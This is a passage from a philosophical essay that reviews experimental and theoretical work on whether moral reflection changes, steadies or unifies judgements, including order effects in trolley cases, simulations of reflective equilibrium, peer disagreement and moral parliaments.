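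Reflection made almost no difference. Kneer and colleagues count only two effects in eighteen comparisons with people who received no special instructions, both in a repeat of the clock experiment with 264 people. In both, people who had more reason to think were more likely to say that Wanda knows the time, the answer most philosophers reject. Only the effect of extra pay was statistically significant when tested separately, and we would expect about one of eighteen comparisons to reach the usual threshold by chance. People who answered slowly or said they enjoy analytical thinking also gave much the same answers as everyone else. The experiments were large enough to detect medium-sized effects but could have missed small ones.

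The results for moral cases are similar. Rehren and Blunden cite Rehren's 2022 systematic review of experiments that encouraged or hindered reflection. Most of the experiments found no significant effect on moral judgement. Rehren also combined the results of the largest group of comparable studies and, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, found no evidence that reflection makes people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

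Reflection may even have roughly the opposite effect to the one Paxton and his colleagues found in their first experiment. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences.

Most of these experiments compare the average answer of people who reflected with that of people who didn't. If reflection made equal numbers of people switch in each direction, as in the example of the hundred people, the averages would be the same and the experiment would not detect the changes.

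Telling people to think may also have less effect than giving them something specific to think about. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) asked people to judge a case in which nearly everyone rejects the action that would save the most lives. Afterwards, participants agreed less strongly with the principle of always saving the most lives, and the change was still there several hours later. Harman's Room 306 is supposed to work on readers in the same way. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned some students in large philosophy classes to study the ethics of eating meat and others to study charitable giving. The students who had studied meat then bought less of it on campus. A follow-up study also found that students bought less meat after such a class.

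The meat studies are better evidence than the laboratory experiments that moral discussion can change people, since they concern a real moral issue and measure what people did. But they are worse evidence about the effect of reasoning in particular, because students who discuss meat with their classmates may be responding to an argument, but may also feel disgust or want the approval of vegetarian classmates.

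### Philosophers and the order of cases

Researchers can test whether reflection makes moral judgements steadier by changing something that shouldn't matter and seeing whether people who reflect are less affected by it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) ran such a test in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects.

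Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem, with a runaway boxcar in place of the trolley. One was Switch, the side-track case. The other was either Push, the footbridge case, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Half were told to consider arguments on both sides and to think about how they would respond to other versions of the case, and had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering.

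The order of the two cases affected all three ratings. The last column gives the size of the effect in standard deviations.

| Case | Average rating when shown first | Average rating when shown second | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

A rating of 4 means neither good nor bad, so people who saw Switch first tended to think diverting the boxcar was slightly good, while those who had just judged one of the other cases tended to think it was slightly bad.

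The instructions to reflect changed people's judgements. Without them, 54% of participants gave both of their cases the same rating, and with them only 39% did. But the order of the cases affected the judgements of people who had reflected just as much, so reflection did not make judgements steadier. It also hardly increased agreement. If a share *x* of a group gives one of two answers, the chance that two people picked at random agree is *x*² + (1 − *x*)², which is 50% for the people who received no instructions and 52% for those who reflected.

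The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as other academics. Among professors who specialise in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers. But there were only 99 specialists, and the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant, so we shouldn't conclude that studying ethics makes people more suggestible.

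Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested the effect of wording. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless officials act. Programme A will save 200 of them, while Programme B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same kind of choice, described by how many people would die. Among philosophers, 79% of those who read about deaths chose the gamble, compared with 32% of those who read about people being saved. Among other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Neither instructions to reflect nor familiarity with the effect reduced it.

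The median participant in the reflection group spent 98 seconds on the first trolley case, twice as long as the median in the other group but far less than Rawls had in mind. The comparison between the two groups is therefore weak evidence about the kind of reflection he meant. Results from people who had thought about these cases long before the experiment are stronger evidence. Of the philosophers, 77% already knew the trolley problem and a related principle, and 40% said they already had a stable opinion about them. The order of the cases affected these philosophers too. The groups of philosophers were small enough that comparisons between them could have missed a modest reduction in the order effect, but not its complete elimination. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed order effects among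 moral philosophers.

Another defence is that real reflection is a conversation, in which someone questions you, varies the example and draws out the implications of what you say. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen holds a view like this, and of the experiments described so far, only the classes on eating meat might satisfy him. Kneer and colleagues reply that the more we demand of reflection, the less likely it is that philosophers engage in it when they judge cases. They also warn against defining reflection so that it is free of the faults that experiments have found. Defining a "proper" process as one that never reaches a monstrous verdict has the same problem.

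People's moral judgements can change even when the wording and order of the dilemmas stay the same. In *How Stable Are Moral Judgments?*, Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked the same people to judge the same sacrificial dilemmas three times, about a week apart, and found that many of their ratings changed. Researchers who compare judgements before and after reflection could therefore mistake ordinary changes for the effect of an argument, unless they include a control group that doesn't reflect.

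### What order effects imply for path dependence

Reflection is path dependent if the view a person ends up with depends on the order in which they meet arguments and experiences. The trolley results let us estimate how common this is, at least for a single judgement. Of the people who judged Push and Switch, 24% rated them equally when Switch came first and 45% did when it came second. The order was random, so the two groups should have been alike in other ways. At least 21% of people would therefore have answered differently about whether the cases are equally bad if they had seen them in the other order. The true figure could be as high as 69%, if nobody would rate the cases equally in both orders.

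This is a problem for reflective equilibrium because it starts from judgements about cases. Two people with the same moral outlook could begin with different judgements just because they read the examples in a different order, then adopt different principles to fit those judgements.

There is less evidence that order affects the principles. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) asked philosophers whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which in this version says that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Of those who had seen Switch first, 62% accepted it, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. In the 2015 study the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect had disappeared. But only 66 of the philosophers in that study were in conditions close to the original ones and hadn't heard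 of this kind of research, too few to settle which result is right.

The later study did find that philosophers' principles could depend on which cases they happened to see. After Drop, 32% said that it is morally better to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way than in a less personal way, compared with 22% after Push. All of them presumably knew already that someone could be pushed off a footbridge, but having just read about it seems to have affected their answers.

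These experiments measure a first reaction, but a person looking for reflective equilibrium is supposed to go back over their judgements. Someone who notices that they condemned Switch only because they had just read about Push can reconsider, but they can't find out how Switch would have struck them if they had read it first. A group of people could do better by meeting the cases in different orders and relying most on the judgements they still share. The judgement that Push is wrong would pass this test, since people on average held it in either order, but the judgement about Switch would not. This method would not protect anyone from influences that the whole group shares, such as growing up in a society that takes slavery for granted. A ninety-second experiment also can't show whether path dependence would persist in an ideally long and well-informed course of reflection.

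### Why an experiment cannot measure improvement by itself

Researchers measure change by comparing a person's judgement after reflection with their earlier judgement, or with the judgement of someone who didn't reflect. They measure steadiness by comparing answers to the same question at different times or in different wordings, and agreement by comparing different people's answers. These comparisons require only a record of what people said, but measuring improvement would require comparing their answers with the right one.

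Kneer and colleagues chose cases on which philosophers mostly agree, so they could treat the philosophers' view as the right answer. They reported that reflection, where it had any effect, moved people away from that view. This is a reasonable way to test whether ordinary people would agree with philosophers if they thought harder, but it does not show whether the philosophers are right. Researchers running a similar test in 1750 might have scored people as wrong for condemning slavery.

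Consistency looks like a more neutral standard. If philosophers choose the gamble when they read about deaths and the safe option when they read about lives saved, at least one of these choices seems to be a mistake. If the gamble is right, philosophers were wrong 21% of the time when they read about deaths and 68% when they read about lives saved, or 44.5% on average. If the safe option is right, they were wrong 55.5% of the time. Suppose reflection led every philosopher to choose the gamble with both wordings. The effect of wording would be gone and everyone would agree, but the error rate would be either zero or 100%, and we couldn't tell which from the experiment.

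Even the claim that somebody made a mistake relies on a moral assumption. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so a person could find either acceptable and choose arbitrarily, and it would then be no mistake to let the wording decide. The psychologist David Mandel has also suggested that some participants may have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved". If so, the two wordings don't describe the same choice, and it could be rational to answer them differently.

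A similar dispute has arisen about one of the cases that Kneer and colleagues used. People are much more willing to say that a film executive knew a new policy would make his films worse than that he knew it would make them better, even when the evidence is the same. The difference was about one standard deviation, and reflection didn't reduce it. Some researchers think the difference is an error. *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect?* (2026) challenges that view with three experiments designed to reduce errors. In one, the researchers explained the effect to participants. If reflection doesn't change a pattern of judgement, either it failed to correct a mistake or there was no mistake, and we need a view about the judgement itself to decide which.

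Likewise, people can accept every figure in the meat studies and still disagree about whether the students improved. Someone who thinks factory farming is wrong will say they did, and a cattle farmer may say that the class misled them.

### Does moral reasoning cause moral progress?

Rehren and Blunden set this difficulty aside by assuming that changes such as the abolition of slavery and the decline of prejudice against gay people were improvements. They ask whether moral reasoning caused these changes. Their main target is Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell's theory that people make moral progress through consistency reasoning. On this theory, a person notices that they judge two cases differently, can't find a morally relevant difference between them, and revises the judgement that seems weaker. If they have also learned more about the people concerned, for example that women do well in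 jobs that had been closed to them, the revision tends to make their views more egalitarian and inclusive.

Kumar and Campbell's evidence that people do change their minds in this way consists of three papers on order effects, including both of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's. Kumar and Campbell think people who judge Push and then Switch see no relevant difference between the two, so they judge them alike. If they are right, an apparent bias is really reasoning. But people who judge Switch first see the same two cases and are less likely to judge them alike, so at best the reasoning works much better when Push comes first. Rehren and Blunden point out that psychologists have other explanations for order effects and that Kumar and Campbell offer no evidence for theirs. They also doubt that we can learn much about racism or sexism from trolley problems.

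They add that the effects are too small. In the 2012 study, seeing Push first moved the average rating of Switch by half a point on a seven-point scale, whereas someone who goes from defending slavery to condemning it has reversed their view. This slightly understates the evidence, since the 2015 study found a shift of a full point, enough to move the average from "good" to "bad". But people had no strong feelings about the judgement that shifted, and the same study found a much smaller shift for Push, which they felt more strongly about.

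Small changes could still add up if people reasoned about an issue many times. Suppose each occasion moves a person by half a point in the same direction, and a fraction *r* of the total shift remains by the next occasion. After many occasions, the total shift approaches 0.5/(1 − *r*). If half of it remains each time, the person never moves by more than one point. To move four points, say from 2 to 6, at least 87.5% of it has to remain. So we need to know how often people reason about moral questions and how long the effects last. Rehren and Blunden say they know of no research that answers either question. The counterexample experiment and the meat classes give some evidence of how long the effects last, but they cover only hours or weeks, and public opinion about slavery took much longer to change.

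Philosophers also appeal to history. Kumar and Campbell argue that people's moral views improved in several periods as they learned more about groups they had looked down on, and that consistency reasoning explains why this learning led to improvement. Rehren and Blunden find gaps at every step of this argument.

- *The same people have to change.* Suppose 40% of a population learns the facts and 40% comes to condemn slavery. These could be the same people, or two groups with no members in common. Reasoning happens in individual minds, so it can explain the connection only if they are largely the same people.
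- *The facts have to come first.* People who have contact with another group tend to be less prejudiced against it, but they may have sought contact because they had already become less prejudiced.
- *Nothing else can be causing both changes.* Education, wealth, an open-minded personality or pressure to conform could lead a person both to learn more about other groups and to adopt more inclusive views.
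- *Reasoning has to be the link.* Learning how badly slaves were treated might change someone's mind through sympathy or shame. In studies of contact between groups, reduced anxiety and greater empathy seem to matter more than knowledge.

Filling these gaps would require repeated measurements of the same people's factual beliefs, moral beliefs and reasoning, along with other things that might have influenced them, and no historical record contains these. Rehren and Blunden therefore consider the historical argument unworkable for now. They are more hopeful about new experiments that test consistency reasoning directly, and about studies that follow people in daily life to see how often they reason about moral questions and whether they stick to their conclusions.

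Their criticism applies only to the idea that progress happens because large numbers of people reason their way to better views, not to the idea that a few people do so and their views then spread through laws, prestige or social pressure. Huemer's reformers, who have slightly better moral views than their neighbours and gradually shift public opinion, could have made progress this way even if most people who came to oppose slavery never thought the matter through.

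## Settling disagreement between people who have both reflected

Reformers who reason their way to a new moral view soon meet people who have thought just as carefully and still disagree. Whether anything can settle their dispute depends on why it persists.

Two people who have both reflected may still disagree about a moral question because they disagree about a fact. For example, they might disagree about the death penalty only because one believes it deters murderers and the other doesn't, and good enough evidence would then end the argument. Or one of them may hold inconsistent views, though pointing this out won't always end the dispute, because people can resolve the same inconsistency in opposite ways.

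Unclear concepts cause other disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of polygamy, which some societies accept and others condemn. If each judgement is tacitly about the speaker's own society, the judgements don't conflict. But clearing up an ambiguity won't end every dispute about a concept. Brun argues that people can defend rival accounts of a contested concept without talking past each other.

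Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) point out in *Bounded Morality* that people with the same values can also disagree because nobody has time to think everything through. One official might consider everyone a new dam would affect but look only a year ahead, while another follows the displaced villagers for decades and ignores everyone else. With more time they might agree. Their model assumes that both officials are approximating the same ideal, so it can't show how many real disputes are like this.

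We can find out whether a disagreement depends on a fact by using the test for factual errors and asking each side what they would think if they were wrong about it. If one person would support the death penalty even if it deterred nobody, and the other would oppose it even if it saved lives, their disagreement doesn't depend on deterrence.

Some disagreements may have none of these causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a moral disagreement "radical" if it would persist in the best conditions that human inquirers could hope for. Horn (2014), in *Three Challenges to Moral Realism*, looks for the "fundamental" disagreements that would most threaten justified belief in objective moral truths. *An Alternative to Relativism* discusses "deep" disagreement, in which nobody makes a mistake. Deep disagreement is a stronger idea than radical disagreement, because a radical disagreement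 could persist even though one side is wrong.

### How much could facts settle?

Michael Dickens thinks almost all moral disagreements would disappear if people knew enough facts. In *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (Philosophical Multicore, 2026), he says that most disputes that seem to be about basic values aren't. For example, people disagree about how to weigh a chicken's suffering against a human's, but he suspects there is a discoverable fact about how the two experiences compare. He also thinks facts about personal identity could refute some theories about whether it is good to create new people.

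One of his examples is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose each person's preferences between risky options are consistent enough to describe with a utility function *u*. Suppose society's preferences are equally consistent, and that society prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. Harsanyi proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of the form

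*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ.

Dickens accepts that the requirement to follow unanimous preferences is a moral one. But he thinks it is a matter of fact whether a utility function can describe a person's welfare, so discovering that fact would take us part of the way to a complete moral theory.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose slavery gives an owner 10 units of welfare and takes 50 from each of five slaves. With equal weights, the total is 10 − 250 = −240. But a slaveholder can satisfy every condition of the theorem while giving himself a weight of 1 and each slave a weight of 0.01. His total is then 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, so he concludes that slavery is an improvement.

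To rule this out, we need the premise that everyone's experiences matter equally, and Dickens doesn't think facts could establish it. He says the same of three other beliefs: that pleasure is good and suffering bad, that other people's experiences matter as well as one's own, and that only experiences are good or bad in themselves. He considers the first two uncontroversial, but many people reject the third and the premise about equality, and he sees no way to settle those disputes. He also notes that for someone living in the 1700s, the equality premise implies that slavery is wrong. So even on his optimistic account, facts could have removed many of the excuses for slavery without establishing the premise that mattered most.

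Some of Dickens's readers disagree with him about more than this. One commenter on *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* denies that only experiences matter, because they would rather have their preferences satisfied than be fooled into thinking they were, even if both felt the same. Another objects that on many moral theories some acts are wrong no matter how many people like the results. Dickens replies that people who hold such theories can still fully agree with a utilitarian about which outcomes are good. That is true, but two people could agree about every outcome in Room 306 and still disagree about whether the doctor may kill the patient.

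A dispute can persist even when it depends on a question of fact. Dickens thinks that comparing different beings' experiences depends on solving the "hard problem" of consciousness, the problem of explaining why physical processes produce experience at all. A commenter doubts that experiments can help much, since people can access only their own consciousness.

### Disagreements that seem to survive shared facts

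In the 1940s the philosopher Richard Brandt lived among the Hopi of Arizona and looked for a moral disagreement that no factual belief could explain. Hopi children sometimes tied birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and the adults didn't object the way white Americans would have. Brandt asked whether the Hopi believed that animals feel no pain or are rewarded after death for their suffering. He found no such belief and concluded that the two groups differed in their basic moral attitudes. Moody-Adams has criticised this conclusion. An outsider can't easily be sure of having found every relevant belief.

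John Doris and Alexandra Plakias use more recent evidence. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett found that white Americans in the South are more likely than those in the North to think violence is an acceptable response to an insult. In one experiment, employers received a letter from a job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight over an insult to his honour, and those in the South and West replied more sympathetically. Cohen and Nisbett trace the difference to settlers from herding societies, where a man with a violent reputation was less likely to lose his cattle to thieves. Doris and Plakias think Northerners and Southerners probably know the same relevant facts, so their disagreement might persist in ideal conditions.

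Doris and his colleagues present this as a tentative conclusion, and they have reason to be cautious. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a realist can answer that few of these people have tried to make their moral views systematic and coherent, and that they might agree if they did. A realist can say the same about the Hopi. The people in both studies share information, but we don't know how much they have reflected on it.

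Utilitarian and Kantian philosophers have reflected a great deal and still disagree about what makes an act right. Singh therefore treats expert disagreement as a separate challenge to moral realism from lay disagreement, though he concludes that realism survives it. Realists have also defended their view by suggesting that people on opposite sides of a moral dispute often have the same moral values. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023) argues that this defence fails.

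To show that a disagreement is radical, we would need a list of everything that counts as a shortcoming, and philosophers disagree about what belongs on it. Peter Singer counts many emotional reactions as distortions, while others think emotions help people notice what matters. Some disputes between philosophers therefore involve a shortcoming by Singer's list but may not by his opponents' list.

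### The problem of the arbiter

A procedure settles a dispute only for people who accept it, and people who disagree about a moral question may also disagree about how to answer it. They could look for a second procedure to choose between the first ones, but they would have to agree on that one too. A commenter on *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* calls this a regress, because any standard for judging moral systems is itself a moral system.

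A group can't use either of two voting rules to choose between them without assuming what it is trying to decide. Suppose a hundred people are choosing whether to make decisions by a simple majority or a two-thirds majority, and sixty prefer the simple majority. Those sixty win if the choice of rule needs only a simple majority, but lose if it needs two-thirds.

People sometimes avoid the problem by agreeing on a procedure before they know its outcome, as two teams accept a referee before a match. This works best when neither side can guess the result. But a slaveholder invited to join Kitcher's ideal conversation, where he would have to sympathise with his slaves, could easily guess how it would end, and he could decline for reasons that seemed good to him.

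Scientists face the same regress in principle, since nobody can prove to an astrologer that failed predictions matter. But most astrologers want their predictions to come true, so they and their critics share a test. People in a moral dispute may also share enough to settle a particular question without an arbiter for all of morality. If both sides' procedures condemn slavery, people on both sides can agree about slavery and keep arguing about procedures.

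### One resting place or several

The philosopher David Lewis thought the common task of philosophers is to find out which equilibria can "withstand examination", as Baumberger and Brun quote him, and that each person then has to settle on one of them. He didn't expect everyone to reach the same views, but he didn't conclude that every equilibrium is equally true. If one careful philosopher says there are no gods and another says there are many, both may have used the right method, but at least one is mistaken. Lewis was writing about philosophy in general, but in ethics his view would allow that a slaveholder might have reasoned well and still been wrong.

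In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit claimed that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He thought that if this were false, it would be hard to defend the idea that people can recognise moral truths. He also thought it was too early to give up hope of agreement, because people have worked on ethics without religious constraints for only a short time.

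Parfit's claim makes a real prediction only if we can identify distorting influences without looking at people's conclusions. Lewis's view requires less agreement, but it is also less useful to people who disagree, because Lewis gives them no further procedure for deciding who is right once each has reached an equilibrium that withstands examination.

### Simulated reasoners

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, tested whether reflection leads people to agree by running the formal model of reflective equilibrium on simulated reasoners. He generated 13,000 sets of seven yes-or-no questions, each set with five to eight random arguments linking the answers, and gave two reasoners different random commitments about each set. Neither reasoner learned the other's views. He counted only full equilibria, which are the highest-scoring equilibria in which the theory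 implies exactly what the reasoner accepts. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one.

Of those starting points, 77% could lead to only one equilibrium each. The other 23% could lead to more than one, because the model breaks ties at random. In 2,444 pairs, each reasoner could reach only one equilibrium, and in 27% of those pairs it was the same one for both.

Full agreement is a strict standard, so Freivogel also checked whether the two reasoners' views were compatible, meaning that someone could hold both sets of views without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% before reflection to 31% after. But 17% of the pairs that started out compatible became incompatible. This happened when only a very complicated theory could have accounted for both reasoners' commitments, so each chose a simpler theory that contradicted the other's.

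A further experiment tested the charge that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. For 30 of these structures, Freivogel tried every possible starting position. Each of the seven questions has three options (yes, no or no view), which gives 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 positions once the empty one is left out. In a typical structure, about 870 of these led to a full equilibrium, and they reached only 22 different equilibria, so reflection eliminated most combinations of views. But in every structure, each answer to each question appeared in at least one equilibrium, so reflection didn't rule out any single judgement.

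Freivogel suggests that reasoners move closer together because the model rewards systematic theories, and there are fewer of those to choose from. He repeated the simulations with other weights.

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Pairs with the same equilibrium | Compatible before | Compatible after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% |
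| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 31% | 5% | 31% |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 24% | 13% | 30% |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% |

These results only partly support his explanation. Agreement was lowest when systematicity had the least weight, but faithfulness had the most weight in the same simulations, and reasoners who stick to different starting points will tend to reach different conclusions. In the three rows where faithfulness is 0.10, the share of pairs reaching the same equilibrium doesn't fall steadily as the weight of systematicity falls. If a preference for simple theories produces agreement, that agreement is evidence of moral truth only if moral truth is simple.

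Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model and found much less agreement. Each of their ten reasoners sorts cases with a rule, which consists of a typical case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an intuition about a case conflicts with the rule, the reasoner can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the typical case or change the limit. Five yes-or-no features give 2⁵ = 32 possible cases, and combining these with four useful limits gives 128 possible equilibria. Two reasoners who each picked one at random would agree less than 1% of the time.

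Reasoners who started with different rules usually ended up in nearly ten different equilibria. Even those who started with the same rule diverged, and they diverged further the more intuitions they had. They converged well only when they also shared much else, including which features they considered most important and the order in which they met the cases.

The second model puts reflection at an unnecessary disadvantage, because its reasoners can never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it. Neither simulation has any moral content, so we can't learn from them whether something about cruelty or fairness would lead real people to the same conclusions. But together the simulations show that two people can each follow a reasonable procedure to the end without making a mistake and still disagree.

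### Could arguments bring everyone to the same view?

*Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* proposes replacing the dispute about moral realism with questions that psychologists could investigate. The post is about which goals to give advanced AI systems, but its hypotheses concern people. One is that arguments can move people to radically different moral views while they endorse every premise and remain satisfied with the result. Another is that some series of arguments would convince everyone and lead them all to the same moral views. A third is that only one such series exists, rather than several that everyone would accept but that lead to different views.

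| Hypothesis | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments can move people far | People change their basic views after an argument and still hold the new ones years later | Changes are small, fade quickly or have nothing to do with how good the argument was |
| One series could convince everyone | A series that convinces people from very different cultures | Careful attempts keep failing at the same premise, and its opponents understand it |
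| The series is unique | People who meet the arguments in different orders end up with the same views | Two series each convince everyone but lead to different views |

Commenters on the post disagree about the first hypothesis. One thinks people mostly form their moral views first and make up reasons for them later, and that when attitudes do change, they often change back within days. The post's writer mentions moving from conservative evangelical ethics to utilitarianism, but admits to spending a lot of time around moral philosophers, who may be unusual. The experiments on reflection mostly found small effects, but few gave participants a long series of arguments. A better test would randomly assign people to months of argument or another activity, then ask about their moral views a few years later.

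A single successful series would confirm the second hypothesis, but no number of failures would refute it, because the right series might not have been found yet. Two successful series with different conclusions would refute the third hypothesis, but no finite number of tests could prove it. *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* also raises the possibility that a person's views never settle and keep changing as they revisit old arguments.

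Even a series that convinced everyone would not show that its conclusion is true, since people can endorse bad arguments. The post sets aside the question of truth as making no practical difference. It adds that a realist whose view would never convince others, even on ideal reflection, is hard to distinguish from an antirealist who wants to impose their values by force. This is unfair to some realists. An abolitionist in 1750 could have believed that certain planters would never be convinced and still kept arguing with everyone else.

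### Disagreeing with an equally good judge

The reasoners in both simulations never learn that someone else has reached a different view. Real people do, and learning this gives them something new to reflect on.

Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) argues that if you consider someone as likely as you to be right about a question, you should give their conclusion the same weight as your own. Suppose two equally good judges watch a close horse race and disagree about which horse won. If each is right with probability *r* and their errors are independent, the chance that the first is right and the second wrong is *r*(1 − *r*), and so is the chance of the reverse. Each should therefore be 50% confident in their own answer, however high *r* is. If one judge were right 90% of the time and the other 80%, the odds in favor of the better judge would be 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, or about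 a 69% chance of being right.

Elga also explains why you shouldn't simply favour your own answer. If you did, after enough disagreements you could conclude that you were the better judge, with no evidence except that the other person kept disagreeing with you.

Elga thinks this doesn't require people to give up most of their controversial moral views, though it seems to. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many related questions, such as whether people have souls and how important rights are. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so even before they discuss abortion, she has no reason to consider Beth equally likely to be right about it, and she can keep her view.

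A slaveholder could use Elga's answer to discount an abolitionist's view, since they would disagree about property, scripture and human nature too. The answer lets people discount others most when their moral outlooks are furthest apart, which is also when they might have the most to learn from each other.

Sarah McGrath (2008), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise*, is less reassuring. She argues that your belief isn't knowledge if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that you are. She thinks many beliefs about the most disputed moral questions fall short of knowledge for this reason. We can identify a good weather forecaster by comparing forecasts with the weather, but we have no similar independent check on who is a good moral judge. Her argument is strongest when two people agree about nearly everything else, because neither can then dismiss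 the other as Ann dismisses Beth.

The number of people on each side also matters if they reached their views independently. An abolitionist in 1750 might have ten neighbours who all think slavery is permissible. If she considers everyone, herself included, 60% likely to be right, each neighbour's judgement multiplies the odds against her by 1.5 and her own divides them by 1.5, so the odds are 1.5⁹, or about 38 to 1, against her. But if all ten neighbours learned their view from the same preacher, they count as one person and the odds are even.

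So the abolitionist had good reason to ask, before deferring to her neighbours, how they came to agree and whether they had money in plantations. The answers would not have made her certain. A person who disagrees with a well-informed, disinterested friend who is usually right about similar questions should become less confident, and should look for the step in their reasoning where they disagree.

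### Settling what to do

People may still have to agree on what to do when their moral beliefs differ. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Toby Newberry and Toby Ord (2021) suggest a way for one person to decide how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person follows their decision. A group could use the same method by giving seats to its members' moral views.

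Suppose a parliament of 100 has to decide whether to permit assisted dying and whether to ban factory farming. Sixty delegates want to permit assisted dying and keep factory farming legal, and they give the first question a weight of 10 and the second a weight of 2. The other forty want the opposite on both questions and reverse the weights. Under majority rule, the sixty win both votes and score 12, the forty score 0, and the majority has no reason to negotiate.

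Newberry and Ord favour a rule under which a motion's chance of passing equals its share of the votes. Under this rule, the sixty can expect 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 without a deal, and the forty can expect 0.4 × 12 = 4.8. If they agree to permit assisted dying and ban factory farming, each side gets 10. Both do better by their own standards, and nobody has to compare one side's 10 with the other's. Nick Bostrom proposed an earlier version in which delegates bargain as if this lottery were real, but the motion with the most votes wins, so that nothing important depends on luck.

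Where people's views don't converge, *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* suggests an idealised form of quadratic voting, in which casting *n* votes on a question costs *n*² credits. If each of the hundred has 104 credits, they can cast 10 votes on the question they care about most and 2 on the other. Assisted dying then wins by 600 votes to 80, and the ban on factory farming wins by 400 to 120. This is the same outcome as the bargain's, reached without negotiation. The post adds that people who also care about how to reason, not just about results, could vote on ways of reasoning too. But they would first have to accept the voting system, which brings back the problem of the arbiter.

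In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people will come to hold the right moral view and act on it. They are more hopeful about a future in which only some people do, provided those people can trade with everyone else. Dickens makes a related point about uncertainty between moral theories. If one theory requires a limited amount of something and another requires as much as possible of something else, we can satisfy the first and devote nearly everything that remains to the second. Compromise is harder when both theories require as much as possible.

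MacAskill and Moorhouse also recognise that trade can go badly. A group with enough power doesn't need to trade, and a group could demand concessions by threatening to do something that others consider terrible. Some people will refuse to bargain at all. Someone who believes factory farming is an atrocity may think it wrong to vote for it in exchange for anything.

Bargains also protect only those who take part or are represented. In 1820 the United States Congress settled a dispute about extending slavery by admitting Missouri as a slave state and Maine as a free one, and banning slavery in most of the western territory north of Missouri's southern border. Opponents and defenders of slavery each got something they wanted, and the agreement lasted more than thirty years. Slaves in Missouri had no vote on it, and slavery remained legal there until 1865.

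## Idealised reflection as the standard of value

A bargain like the Missouri Compromise settles what people will do but leaves open who was right. Idealising subjectivists do have an answer to that question, though they give it for one person at a time. Their general formula, which Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, states at greater length, is:

*X* is valuable for *A* if and only if, and because, *A* would value *X* after idealisation.

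"Valuable for *A*" means that *X* gives *A* reasons to act, whether or not *X* benefits *A*. A realist could accept the formula if the words "and because" were removed. The formula's implications depend on what happens during idealisation and on which of *A*'s attitudes afterwards count as valuing.

### Whose responses count?

Philosophers have specified the formula in different ways. Roderick Firth described an ideal observer, Richard Brandt a kind of psychotherapy, and Peter Railton an ideal adviser. David Lewis asked what people would want if they had better imagination, and Michael Smith asked what they would want if they were perfectly rational.

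| Version | Who undergoes idealisation | What they gain | Whose verdict counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firth, 1952 | An imaginary observer | Knowledge of all non-moral facts, vivid imagination, consistency, no personal interests or passions | The observer's, for everyone |
| Brandt, 1979 | The person | Repeated, vivid thought about the available facts | The person's own, through the desires that remain |
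| Railton, 1986 | An improved version of the person | Full information and no errors of reasoning | The improved version's, about what the actual person should want |
| Lewis, 1989 | "We", meaning the speaker and people like them | The fullest possible imaginative grasp of the thing in question | Ours, about what we would want to want |
| Smith, 1994 | Any rational agent | All relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and coherent desires | The one that all fully rational agents would share |

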